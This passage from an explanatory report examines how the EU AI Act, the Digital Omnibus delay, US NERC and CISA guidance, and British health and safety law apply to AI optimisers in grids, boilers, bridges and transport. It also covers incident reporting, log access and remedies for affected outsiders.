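| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse. |
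| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions. |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions. |
| Warns a control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several. |
| Forecasts grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to potential harm. |

These examples are not settled law. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amended definition became law, and took comments until 23 June. In September its website still listed them as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published since. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a final version is expected before the high-risk duties start. It will not be binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines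 on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), but regulators will probably treat it as a benchmark.

There is a reasonable case for not counting indirect effects. Almost any forecast can affect a grid somehow, so counting them would bring nearly every tool in a control room under the rules. Grids also have reserves, relays and staff to limit the harm from a bad forecast. If the paperwork led a company to give up a tool that warns of outages, its customers would be less safe. The European Commission points out that a false warning from such a tool does not itself cause an outage.

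The imbalance forecast is the hardest example to defend. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is indirect. That requirement of directness comes from the Act's preamble, not from the definition, which requires only that failure endanger people or property.

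The same draft is stricter about boilers. Software that improves combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) notes that calling a product a "performance optimiser" will not exempt it from this classification if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard. A boiler has fewer safeguards than a grid to stop a mistake from killing someone, which partly explains the difference, although a grid failure can endanger millions of people at once.

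The Commission's reasoning about necessity also seems inconsistent. It treats the bridge monitor as a safety component partly because people could manage the bridge without it, as with an emergency button, but it excludes the traffic analysis partly because traffic systems can function without it. If being unnecessary can count both for and against a system, providers cannot use it to decide whether their system is a safety component.

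Another objection is that several of the examples rely on a human supervisor. PJM's dispatchers have at most two and a half minutes to review a plan that already incorporates the forecast. Supervision is also local, and a classification that considers one system and one user at a time misses errors that many users share. If 20 traders rely on the same imbalance forecast, and one error makes each of them misjudge its position by 50 MW in the same direction, the grid is out by 1,000 MW. With separate forecasts, independent errors of that size would typically add up to only about 220 MW.

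Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, object more generally to rules based on failure. They argue that the most serious AI vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure come less from malfunction than from designs that don't anticipate surprises. Their argument is conceptual and includes no count of incidents, but it fits what happened in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars waited for answers because the company's own rule required it.

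### A later start, and an exemption for existing systems

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). Duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

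A type of system on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

This is a large exemption for infrastructure, because control software can stay in service for decades. An optimiser can also become more dangerous without a change to its design if its surroundings change, for example when the homes that share its transformer switch to heat pumps. It is less clear whether retraining a learned controller on new data would count as a design change.

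The amendments also mean that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which can include warehouse robots. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### American advice and American rules

In the United States, the documents that discuss AI in control systems are mostly advice, while the binding rules mostly do not mention AI.

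In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. The voluntary guidance advises operators to weigh whether AI is worth its added risks, to test it before relying on it, and to keep people responsible for decisions and able to remove the AI from the process. It says language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. It also warns that staff may come to depend on AI and lose their skills, which can happen even when the software works well.

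The Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (November 2024) is also voluntary. It divides responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Its risk categories include failures of design and implementation as well as attacks, so it can cover a badly specified objective. An advisory board set up under a 2023 executive order helped develop it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the policy that the framework was meant to support. The revocation removed no legal duty, because the framework had never created one.

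NERC's reliability standards, which FERC approves, are binding, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. They apply whatever software the operator uses, so a dispatch plan that breaks the N-1 rule is treated the same whether the optimiser malfunctioned or did what its programmers intended. A transmission operator must keep the grid within its limits and assess its condition at least every 30 minutes. People with NERC certification must staff the control room, though they may not be able to follow what the software has done.

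These standards protect the bulk grid, but not everyone who depends on it. The federal statute behind them excludes local distribution, so they would not stop cars from overloading a street's transformer or a utility from locking thermostats in Colorado. They can be revised to cover a neglected harm once investigators have documented it. NERC revised its emergency standard to require that load-shedding plans identify critical gas facilities and give them priority, but only after the Texas freeze had shown the need for this. The revision took effect in October 2024.

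NERC's white paper on machine learning in real-time operations is also advice. FERC appears to have issued no rule specifically on AI in control rooms.

### Britain's general duty

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is better suited to an optimiser that causes harm without malfunctioning. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Section 2 sets a similar duty towards employees. Both duties apply whether or not a machine has failed, and whether or not it uses AI.

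The prosecution does not have to show that anyone was hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over cooling towers that could have spread the bacteria behind legionnaires' disease, although nobody had proved that any passer-by had breathed them in. A company that claims it did everything reasonably practicable has to prove it.

This would change how a case over a pick rate is argued. In Washington State, the regulator had to link injury rates persuasively to particular jobs, and the judge found that it had not. A British prosecutor would still have to prove that the pace created a real risk, but the employer would then have to show that a limit like Elderwand's was not reasonably practicable. That would be harder to show if its own staff had proposed such a limit.

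The duty is vague until a regulator or a court applies it, whereas a provider can at least look up the EU's examples. HSE, which enforces much of the duty, cannot investigate every workplace. The duty also covers only health and safety, so it does little about harms such as a longer commute. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, published guidance on AI in 2025, but it is advisory.

A law can also regulate design without imposing a general duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess every year the systemic risks that come from the design or functioning of their services. Google Maps is one of these platforms, so its routing can be reviewed even if it has not malfunctioned. The risks listed in the Act include serious effects on public security and people's well-being. Sending drivers towards a wildfire might qualify, but extra traffic in one small town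 probably would not.

### Who has to report an incident

The AI Act's reporting rule is broader than its safety-component test. Article 73, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after an infrastructure disruption. Reports normally go to a national authority, but Orrick explains that the EU's AI Office receives them for some systems, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

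But the Act doesn't require anyone to report incidents involving excluded systems, so nobody has to report the imbalance forecast that misled 20 traders. The word "irreversible" may also rule out most power cuts, since operators usually restore power within hours or days. The reporting rule will have little effect on infrastructure until December 2027, when the high-risk classification starts to apply.

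American grid operators must report major disturbances to NERC, generally within 24 hours, and the most serious ones to the Department of Energy within an hour. Companies that run driverless cars must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, but that rule does not cover a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. In Britain, employers must report deaths and certain injuries from work accidents, including some injuries to the public. None of these rules requires anyone to report lost sleep or slower journeys.

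### Who can demand the logs

High-risk systems in the EU must record events automatically, and the companies involved must keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a blackout but short for back injuries or noise, which may take years to show a pattern. Authorities can demand the logs. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also carry out inspections, examine the software and order a company to retain data, according to DLA Piper. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights must request the logs through the market surveillance authority, unless they have separate powers to go directly to the company.

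A resident or an injured worker cannot demand the logs under the Act. In the United States, FERC and NERC can require records from the companies they regulate, but an outsider usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before a court orders disclosure. British safety inspectors can seize documents, but they do not have to share them with nearby residents.

### What an affected outsider can do

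Anyone in the EU who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. A household that an AI system disconnected from the grid therefore has no right to an explanation under that article, though a rejected job applicant may have one.

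A separate law, the new EU Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for harm from defective products sold from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a badly designed system can be defective even when it works as planned. Bystanders can claim, and if a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The directive is probably the strongest remedy for people physically injured by an optimiser. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property, but not lost time or a noisier street.

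In Britain, outsiders cannot sue for a breach of the general safety duty, but they can complain to the regulator or bring an ordinary claim for negligence or nuisance. Outsiders in the United States can bring such claims too, but some operators have legal protection against them. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which bars most lawsuits against it, including those over the 2021 power cuts.

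Challenging a public decision is sometimes easier than winning damages. Phoenix got its flight paths reconsidered because a federal agency had approved them and had to justify that decision in court. A town that objects to an app's routes has no similar government approval to challenge.
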